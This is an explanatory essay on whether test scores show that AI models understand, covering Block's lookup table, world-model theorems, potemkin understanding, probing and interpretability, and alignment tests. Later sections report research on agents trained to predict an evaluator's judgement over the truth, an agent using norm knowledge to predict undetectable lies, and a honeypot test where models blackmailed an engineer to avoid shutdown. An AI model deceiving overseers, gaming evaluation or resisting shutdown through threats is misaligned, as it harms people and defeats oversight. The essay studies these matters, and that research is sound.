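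Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge could say just ten different things at each of 100 turns, the table would need to hold 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If it could exist and would lack intelligence, then intelligence can't consist in behavior alone.

A smaller table is easy to build. Suppose the recipe company cares only about whole numbers, with up to 1,000 grams of an ingredient and up to 100 guests both before and after scaling. A table of all 10 million answers (1,000 × 100 × 100) would fit on a phone, and it would handle a ratio of seven to three as reliably as doubling. If understanding a concept means applying it correctly in every relevant case, as Mancoridis and colleagues proposed, the table understands scaling for these quantities. Many people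 would say instead that only the person who calculated the entries understood anything.

One published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behavior rather than its processing. For instance, a machine whose table was compiled last year can't discuss this morning's news. Someone could answer that a larger table would have entries for every possible morning's news, and the disagreement would then be about which behavior should count.

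Block also points out that ordinary descriptions of behavior already assume something about its causes. The same motions could be a throw or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on what caused them. Similarly, a researcher who writes that a model "found the ratio" is assuming something about how the model produced the number it printed.

Many philosophers hold instead that understanding a subject requires grasping how its facts depend on one another, and that a person could know each fact without grasping this. In a 2023 survey of the debate about language models, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer linked human understanding to concepts and compact mental models, and allowed that other kinds of understanding may exist. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz proposed in 2025 that understanding comes in three tiers. In the first, a model could connect the different appearances of one thing.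 In the second, it could keep track of facts about the world, and in the third, it could replace a list of memorized facts with a compact procedure that generates them. The recipe table would not reach the third tier, because it stores each answer separately.

If these accounts are right, a test score supports a claim of understanding only if it is evidence about the model's internal organization. The most rigorous attempts to infer internal organization from performance come from decision theory.

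### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that makes a decision from information, so an image classifier counts.

A causal model consists of a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the probability of each variable's values for every combination of its direct causes' values. Unlike a record of correlations, it predicts what will happen if someone changes one of the variables. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an agent's regret is the expected score of the best possible policy minus the agent's own.

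The theorem covers shifts that Richens and Everitt call local interventions. Each changes one variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant, or turning every yes into a no. The agent must do well under every such change to every variable in the environment, and under every mixture of them, in which one change happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is told which shift has occurred but can't retrain. An agent that has to detect the shift faces a harder task, so it needs at least as much knowledge.

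A small example shows how the choices reveal the model. An agent must pick boots or shoes before it sees a lawn. It scores 1 for boots on wet grass or shoes on dry grass, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter who knows these scores wants to find p, the probability that the grass is wet when the sprinkler is on.

1. The experimenter tells the agent that the sprinkler is on. With probability q nobody touches the lawn, and with probability 1 − q someone keeps the grass dry.
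2. The grass is then wet with probability p × q, so boots are the better choice if p × q is more than one half.
3. The experimenter raises q from 0 to 1 and notes where the agent changes from shoes to boots. If that happens at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

The experimenter then repeats the procedure with the sprinkler off, mixing in a chance that someone wets the grass. Suppose the agent's choices now imply a 10% chance of wet grass, compared with 80% when the sprinkler was on. The sprinkler therefore affects the grass. In a third series, the experimenter doesn't control the sprinkler. If the choices then imply a 31% chance of wet grass, the sprinkler must be on 30% of the time, since 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The experimenter has recovered the whole model without looking at the lawn or inside the agent.

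An imperfect agent's choices give a less precise estimate of p. If its regret is at most 0.1, it may choose wrongly whenever the two options differ by 0.1 or less. The change to boots could then come anywhere from q = 0.5625 to q = 0.6875, and the estimate of p could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt show that, in general, the recovered model is exact for a perfect agent and its error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. The recovered model may also omit weak causal links.

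The proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment (wearing boots doesn't make grass wet) and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. It also excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable affects how much the score varies but never its average. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

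The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Records of when the sprinkler was on and when the grass was wet are equally consistent with the sprinkler wetting the grass and with wet grass setting off the sprinkler. Unless the training data or some further assumption establishes which causes the other, no amount of such records can produce an agent that handles every shift.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these shifts, and for any other objective defined on the same variables. They summarize their results as "No competence without understanding", where understanding means having learned a causal model. This is close to the accounts that emphasize connections, because a causal model consists of connections.

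### Goals that take many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their environments have a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

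In the simplest goals, the agent must reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also require several of these in order, or include alternatives. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

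Suppose a push opens a sticky door with an unknown probability p. The experimenter gives the robot a choice between two ways to succeed:

- press the red button, then push the door on 20 separate occasions and have it open at most k times;
- press the blue button, then do the same and have it open more than k times.

The robot's first press shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If p is 0.3, the door opens at most 5 times with probability 41.6% and at most 6 times with probability 60.8%, so a perfect robot presses blue for every k up to 5 and red from 6 onward. The experimenter divides 6 by 20 and gets 0.30, which happens to be exactly p. A robot with δ = 0.5 might switch to red at 5, 6 or 7, giving an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

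Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate p̂ is never more than

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Twenty pushes require a goal of depth 41, because each push takes two steps and the button takes one. Two hundred pushes require depth 401. For the door with p = 0.3, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 41 | Depth 401 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.034 |
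| 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
| 0.9 | 0.324 | 0.102 |

Even a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 401 must have the probability about right. The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the door opened on 1% of pushes, a robot with δ = 0.1 at depth 41 could be wrong by up to 2.3 percentage points, so it might treat the door as permanently stuck.

The theorem doesn't cover goals that the agent must achieve with its next step, and a second theorem shows that no similar result is possible for them. For example, if pushing and pulling are equally likely to open a door, an agent can choose perfectly without knowing whether that likelihood is 1% or 99%.

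Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. These agents planned with an explicit model learned from their experience, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but not that an agent built another way would acquire one.

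### Randomness, poor visibility and memory

Two 2026 papers removed some of these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't fully see their environment. The extended result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between red and blue always gets at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices contain no information about the door.

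Cifuentes notes that the theorem oddly holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the agent can wander at random after its first choice until it has made all its attempts, since there is no time limit. It only needs to calculate which outcome is more likely, and it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. An agent could therefore meet the conditions for these goals with much less ability than people usually mean by navigation, although it must still have the probabilities right.

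In the earlier theorems, the agent knows which environment it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must work this out from experience. It proves that when two environments look identical at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory states in each. The difference ranges from 0, when the distributions of memory states are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. If the agent picks the wrong kind of action at most 10% of the time in each environment, the difference must be at least 0.8.

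One example is a corridor that forks up and down. In half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can find out only by trying one. Guessing every time would succeed in half the episodes. Over eight training runs, an agent without memory averaged 19% success because it often failed to commit to a branch before time ran out. An agent that could see its last few moves reached 88%, and two with a learned memory reached 75% and 78%. From the memory of these three agents, a simple classifier could identify which controls were in force with at least 97% accuracy, but only after the agents had tried a branch and come back.

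That is one fact about the environment, and a single bit could store it. Yamin and colleagues prove a second theorem, in which memory contains enough to reconstruct the probabilities of what happens next. This theorem also assumes that memory is good enough to predict how well each action would do on a set of one-step test goals. The value of each goal is an average over possible next states, so assuming that an agent can predict these values for enough goals already assumes most of the model. Good performance alone guarantees only that memory distinguishes environments that call for different actions.

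### From a theorem to a benchmark score

These theorems assume much more than a benchmark score can show. The first theorem requires low regret on every shift in an infinite family, whereas a score is an average over a finite number of cases. A model can average 95% over 20 shifts and still fail completely on one of them.

Even a perfect score can reveal very little. Suppose the experimenter tests the boots agent only at q = 0.5 and q = 1. For any p between 0.5 and 1, shoes are right in the first case and boots in the second, so an agent could score perfectly with a very wrong belief about the sprinkler. Adding tests at q = 0.6 and q = 0.65 narrows the range to between 0.77 and 0.83. These tests help because agents with different beliefs about the sprinkler choose differently there, just as ratios of seven to three separated the rule from the doubling trick.

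Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle a smaller set of shifts must still have learned some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it. The 2025 proof requires less than its statement suggests, since it uses only a small set of either-or goals for each probability. An agent could be tested on such goals in a simple environment. Ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks are a poor substitute because they rarely vary one cause at a time. Each answer also ends the task, so they resemble the one-step goals from which nothing can be inferred.

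Using the theorems to predict performance is also somewhat circular. Anyone who had confirmed low regret across the whole family of shifts would already know that the agent copes with those shifts, without having to infer it from understanding. The theorems also show that the agent's choices contain enough information to pursue other objectives in the same environment, but they don't establish whether the agent itself would use the information that way.

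The theorems may be more useful for revealing failures. If an experimenter follows the procedure and gets a probability that is far wrong, the agent must do badly on some shift or goal in the family, even if it has passed every test so far. The experimenter can then use the recovered model to work out where the failure might be.

### Would Block's table pass?

A table like Block's could meet the conditions of these theorems, although his original answers a judge and takes no actions in a changing environment. Richens and Everitt represent the agent as a map from each shift to a policy and leave open how it produces the policy, so a table qualifies. Since the family of mixtures is infinite, the table would need a fine grid of values of q and would round to the nearest entry, which adds only a little regret. The 2025 setting has finitely many states and finitely many goals of a given depth,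 so a large enough table could list the best action for each state and each stage of progress toward each goal.

For the boots agent, part of the table might list values of q, with "shoes" next to 0.61 and 0.62 and "boots" next to 0.63 and 0.64. A reader who knows the scoring rule can work out from these entries that the sprinkler wets the grass about 80% of the time. But 0.8 isn't in the table, and the agent never uses it to look up an answer.

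The theorems therefore concern the information in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, meaning that someone with the right procedure can extract it. This doesn't establish that the agent plans with the model or what the agent knows. To support a claim about mechanism, researchers would have to look inside the network for further evidence, such as a distinct part that represents the sprinkler's effect and that changes the agent's choices when someone alters it.

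Dennett and Block could both accept the proofs. Someone with Dennett's view could conclude that a table this good has whatever understanding its performance displays. For Block, the table shows that an agent can satisfy the theorems without understanding anything. The proofs do limit how the table could have been made. Its entries depend on how the sprinkler works, so whoever compiled it must have known that or run a very large number of trials. Leaked test answers give a language model a similar small table, compiled by the people who solved the problems.

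A model's size gives a practical argument against lookup tables. A model with a trillion parameters cannot store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, so if it can hold a sensible conversation on almost anything, it must be computing its replies in some more compact way. This is good evidence against a pure lookup table, but it relies on a fact about the machine as well as on its behavior. The argument is weak for narrow skills, since a model of that size could easily store 10 million recipe answers. It also doesn't rule out a collection of shortcuts, which can be just as compact. For example, the rule that a sentence implies anything made from its own words takes very little space and gives thousands of correct answers on MNLI.

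### Knowing how the world works and caring about a rule

All the recovery procedures assume that the experimenter knows the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning derives choices from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the choices and a world model. Their own procedure infers the world model from the choices and the goal. The choices alone don't determine either the goal or the world model.

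Suppose the agent switches from shoes to boots at q = 0.625. It might believe that the sprinkler wets the grass 80% of the time and mind both mistakes equally, or it might believe that the figure is 40% and mind wet shoes three times as much as unnecessary boots. The experimenter can find out which by telling the agent that someone will wet the grass with probability r and otherwise keep it dry. In the first case the agent switches at r = 0.5, and in the second at r = 0.25. This test works because the experimenter can control the grass directly.

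Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine a case in which an agent's trainers can't do this. The trainers want an honest agent, one that answers each question with whatever its own model of the world makes most probable. In suitable environments, a capable enough agent's honest answers are always true, so rewarding true answers seems like a way to train honesty.

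The reward depends on what an evaluator believes. In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every training label is right, an agent that reports whether the code is correct earns full reward, and so does an agent that predicts what the engineer would say. The two give different answers only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second agent, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, may have an excellent causal model, including a model of the engineer.

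They prove two results about it. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an agent could learn their pattern, every agent that gets the highest possible reward under all shifts is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce either an honest agent or an evaluation simulator. The second result doesn't give a probability for either outcome, and real training methods could favor honesty for reasons it leaves out. Both results concern questions about the values of variables, in a vocabulary that the agent and its trainers share.

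Similarly, an agent can know a norm without being committed to it. It could have an accurate model of why people object to lying, including whom a lie harms and how it damages trust, and use that model to predict which lies nobody would discover.

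## What do coherence tests and a look inside the model add?

Many right answers to one kind of question may not show how a model reached them. Researchers can learn more by testing the same knowledge with different kinds of questions and checking whether the answers are consistent, or by examining the numbers inside the network as it answers.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues built their tests on the idea that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Suppose people held only three views of what makes a poem a haiku. The first, which is correct for this example, is that the lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables. The second also allows 8 syllables in the middle line, and the third also requires the lines to rhyme. Two poems would then be enough to test which view someone holds. Anyone who accepts a 5-8-5 poem holds the second view, anyone who rejects an unrhymed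 5-7-5 poem holds the third, and anyone who judges both poems correctly holds the first.

They call such a set of questions a keystone set. Write F for the set of all interpretations that people might have, and f* for the correct one. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that, for any interpretation f in F,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

The guarantee covers only the interpretations in F. A model might accept every 5-7-5 poem except those that mention a number. No examiner would think to test for that, and the model would pass if neither poem mentioned a number. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, for cases where a model answers the whole keystone set correctly but has the wrong interpretation.

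"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models can use concepts they define correctly. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked for a change to an existing one. They also got about 28% of the questions wrong when deciding whether an example fitted the concept. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55, because it uses a scale on which guessing, which gets half the questions wrong, scores 1. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

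A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply. The criticized paper's argument requires that people who define a concept correctly rarely fail tasks that require applying it, but nobody gave the tasks to people. The critic still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, and counts the result as some evidence that the models generalize poorly.

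Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed the worry that a correct definition alone is too little evidence of understanding. In a simulation, they also required several correct classifications, which made success on ten further questions only modestly more likely. The simulation doesn't replace a comparison with humans. Some of the failures may also have a narrower cause. Rhyme depends on sound, but a language model receives text as chunks of letters that don't directly show how words are pronounced, so it could understand what a rhyme is and still misjudge which words rhyme.

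### Does the model agree with itself?

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its own text and asked whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so in fewer than 2%. The average across models was 11%.

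They then extended this to a procedure without human graders. When a model answered a benchmark question correctly, they asked it to write five related questions, answer them, and grade the answers. Sometimes they asked for a slightly wrong answer instead, so that a model couldn't do well by approving everything. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. For example, Claude correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and then rejected its own answer.

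Mancoridis and colleagues describe this rate as a lower bound. If the grade contradicts the answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the procedure misses any mistake the model approves. The rate is a lower bound on errors, however, and an error can be a slip rather than a misconception. The two measures also gave different results for o3-mini, which was the most coherent model on the first test but gave unexpected grades in 33% of cases on the second.

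The results for newer models are similar. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 when judging their own examples and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. The average is 0.78, which is equivalent to the 11% from 2025. These results show that models still contradict themselves, but they don't measure progress since 2025, because the concepts and most of the models were different.

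Self-consistency doesn't show that a model is correct either. Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions. This pattern appeared across models, but within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on it. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

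One test suggests how the pattern could arise. It checks whether a model will endorse its own incomplete explanation for a right answer, and leaving it out of the consistency score greatly weakened the link with mistakes. In questions about triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), models often gave broadly right advice but left out warning signs. A model will agree with itself if it applies the same low standard when it writes and when it checks, or if it tends to say yes. Mancoridis and Hitzig say they have not fully separated this tendency to say yes from consistency. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a model understands a concept correctly, though a contradiction is good evidence that it lacks a stable grasp of the concept.

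### From orbits to forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model had learned by teaching it something new. A learner that sees only a few examples has to extrapolate, and the kinds of rules it tends to adopt are called its inductive bias. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics needs only a few measurements to work out the force on a planet anywhere in its orbit, and a model that has learned the mechanics should need only a few as well.

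They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits in the 17th century, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

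The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of this force. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method wasn't at fault.

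They found a similar gap with the board game Othello, which they gave to models as plain lists of moves. The models' top choice was a legal move about 90% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned them on small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A model that tracks the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same position. The transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.70 on this measure after learning Othello and 0.71 without that training. Four other designs did improve with Othello training, but every design got worse at telling different positions apart. The models tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same next moves, which is enough to predict a legal move but not to count the pieces.

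### Reading a model's internal states

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from these activations, without changing the network. For instance, if the recipe model computes ratios, a probe might predict 2.5 from its activations when a recipe for four has to serve ten.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, used a probe to challenge the result about forces. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of obtaining the force on a planet, on 50 test sets whose conditions differed from those in training.

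| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

A linear probe only multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds the results, so it can't do much of the physics itself. Internò and colleagues conclude that the model had encoded the force and that fine-tuning destroyed the encoding. The star always had the same mass in the fine-tuning data, and training on those data weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance, which are needed to calculate the force. Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars that the original network predicted poorly, the correlation was 0.71 after full fine-tuning and at most about 0.2 with the linear probe.

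Liu, Sanborn and colleagues explain the failure differently in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbors. It learned this imperfectly, which makes distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the models could see. The table gives the share of variation that linear probes explained, where 1 is perfect.

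| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The reason is easiest to see with two positions. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² × acceleration.

The first two terms are already in the input, so the model only has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The models that fitted an ellipse also made better long-range predictions. A model can therefore fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned Kepler's, which is also true of these orbits.

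A powerful probe may learn to compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the network. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to encode them, so a high score means that the probe can memorize. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the real task is evidence about the network. The probe on raw positions is a similar check, because it shows how much of the force a probe can recover from the input alone.

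Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the model's activations contain the information. The recipe model might encode the ratio of 2.5 and still double the flour. Vafa and colleagues point out that many quantities may be readable from the same activations, and that a probe doesn't show which ones the model uses. The theorems about agents that succeed at enough goals have the same limitation.

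### Changing an internal state

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose the engineers think they have found where the recipe model stores the ratio.

1. They ask it to scale 250 grams of flour from four people to ten. The ratio is 2.5 and the answer is 625.
2. They ask it to scale 100 grams of sugar from four people to twelve. The ratio is 3 and the answer is 300.
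3. They run the first question again, but replace the supposed ratio with the one from the second run.

If they are right, the model should now answer 750, which was not the answer to either question. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output. A high value is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because swapping information the model ignored would normally change nothing.

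In practice, the ratio would probably not sit in a single neuron. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into new variables, one of which is meant to stand for the ratio. They make the swap in that variable and convert the result back into activations. How much a successful swap shows depends on how flexible the map is.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that each possible output can be produced by some activations. The first condition lets the map sort activations by any variable the experimenter chooses, much as a lookup table could. The second lets it send each swapped state to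 a state that produces the predicted answer.

They also found such maps in practice. In their language task, a model reads a short text about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, that stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named and then chooses the other one. With a flexible map, language models with random parameters, which could not do the task, reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that it works on new examples, yet these maps also succeeded on held-out swaps. Someone who saw only the 100% accuracy would conclude that an untrained network had learned the algorithm.

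Restricting the maps to linear ones is a sensible defense, because in the same experiment linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model was fully trained. The restriction may also exclude little that matters. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causally relevant variable in a nonlinear form, although small networks do.

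But linear maps can mislead too, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a thought experiment. Suppose a model writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. We add a neuron that holds −1 if the subject is a man and +1 if it is a woman. It has no connections to anything later in the network, so it can't affect any output. Suppose another internal value, which does control the verb, is −0.5 for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. The pair of values is then (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (+1, −0.5) for "the woman".

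A new variable could instead run diagonally, at 45 degrees to both values. Copying it from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man adds 1 to each value and gives (0, +0.5). The verb changes to "are", as if the model made verbs plural for women. This happens because the two sentences differ in the gender neuron, and copying the diagonal variable transfers part of that difference to the value that controls the verb, a connection the model itself never makes. The researchers call this a parasite feature and report using linear maps to find such features in trained models, in both verb agreement and two-digit addition.

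In the thought experiment, deleting the gender neuron would expose the error, because every ordinary answer would stay the same. Real models rarely have a neuron so clearly disconnected. Sutter and colleagues conclude that a feature the model uses must pass the swap test, but that passing is not enough to show the model uses it.

### Recovering a whole procedure

The strongest evidence for a mechanism is an account of the whole computation, from input to output, that also predicts what happens when someone removes a part. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues gave such an account for a small network that adds numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. Clocks add hours modulo 12 in the same way. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because 9 is at 270 degrees, 5 more hours add 150, and 420 degrees is the same direction as 60, the position of two o'clock.

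The network had learned to turn each number into positions on several circles. For each circle it computed the sine and cosine of the two numbers' angles, then combined them with school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb).

The network scored every possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the circles, where a and b are the two numbers and w sets how far around each circle a step goes. This sum is largest when c is the right answer. Removing these circles ruined the network's answers, while removing the other periodic patterns did no harm.

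This explains why the network is right about pairs it never saw in training, which no test score could do. But other networks with the same score may work differently. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to the network's design could produce a different procedure for the same task.

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how language models with several billion parameters do arithmetic. They found no single algorithm, but a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and make certain answers more likely. For 47 + 38, one neuron might make answers from 80 to 89 more likely, and another might do the same for answers ending in 5. Together they pick out 85, although neither computes the sum. When the researchers switched off the neurons for a particular pattern, accuracy fell mainly on the problems that fit that pattern.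 Vafa and colleagues see their Othello results as a similar case.

The two accounts imply different results on new data. The circles work for every pair of numbers in the network's range, while a bag of heuristics works where enough of its patterns overlap and may fail on a sum that looks no harder than the others. Both could get the same score on an ordinary arithmetic test. But the distinction may be less sharp in large models. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that language models of this size place numbers on a helix and add them partly by a clock-like rotation. Neurons that read from such a helix could look like separate heuristics, so both accounts could be partly right.

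Nobody has recovered the whole computation of a leading language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, which could widen as models grow. By mid-2024, researchers could extract millions of candidate features from models with billions of parameters, but a list of features doesn't explain how a model computes its outputs. The review lists incompleteness and the difficulty of extending results to larger models among the open problems, and warns that partial understanding can create false confidence. For now, internal evidence can support a claim about one narrow mechanism much better than a claim that a model understands a subject.

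### What a failure leaves open

The dispute about orbits shows that failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied an old distinction from linguistics, between competence and performance, to comparisons of people and machines. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired or interrupted can make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. Firestone argued that a comparison is fair only if it allows for such limits on both sides, for example by placing the machine's limits on people or human limits on the machine.

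A model can fail a test because it knows the concept. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models had to spot faulty definitions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted some that lacked an essential part. Their written reasoning included the missing part, which they had filled in from their own knowledge. Models that didn't reason first took the wording more literally and noticed the gap. The stronger models were wrong to accept these definitions, since the task was to judge them as written, but this mistake doesn't show that they didn't know what the terms meant.

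A dispute in June 2025 concerned reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested such models on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to about zero by ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues presented this drop as a limit on the models' reasoning.

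Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test failed to separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. Fifteen disks require 32,767 moves. At five tokens per move (a token is a short piece of text), the list would take more than 160,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. Models could write a short program that prints the moves when Lawsen asked for one. Some of the test's puzzles about ferrying people across a river had no solution, but the models still lost marks for not solving them.

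The length limit can't explain every failure, because the models also failed with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves and would fit easily. But a list that long is still easy to get wrong. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 has about a 36% chance (0.999¹⁰²³) of completing all 1,023. The Apple team found that giving the models the algorithm didn't help, which is what we'd expect if the difficulty was in carrying out the steps rather than in knowing them. The program isn't conclusive either, since many programming textbooks include solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and a model could have reproduced one from memory.

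The most informative failure was on a smaller puzzle, a river crossing with three pairs of people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four moves of the river crossing, which takes only 11. The length of the answer can't explain this failure, and the puzzle is solvable. The Apple team suggested that the model had probably seen few river crossings of that size in training.

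## Do gains on new alignment tests show that a model learned the values?

Good conduct is harder to test than the answer to a river-crossing puzzle, which a program can check. Developers also can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they hope for alignment generalization, in which a model trained to behave well also does so in situations absent from its training. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI reported large gains in such situations, and often explained them by saying that the models had learned reasons, values or traits.

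Saying that a model learned the values is a stronger claim than saying that it understands them, since a model that has learned a value must also act on what it knows. Weaker explanations would account for the same good scores. The model may have learned to imitate careful answers, to follow an instruction it no longer sees, or to think about AI safety whenever a scenario involves an AI.

Much of the evidence comes from honeypot tests, staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. In a well-known 2025 test, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

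### Rehearsing the test or giving advice

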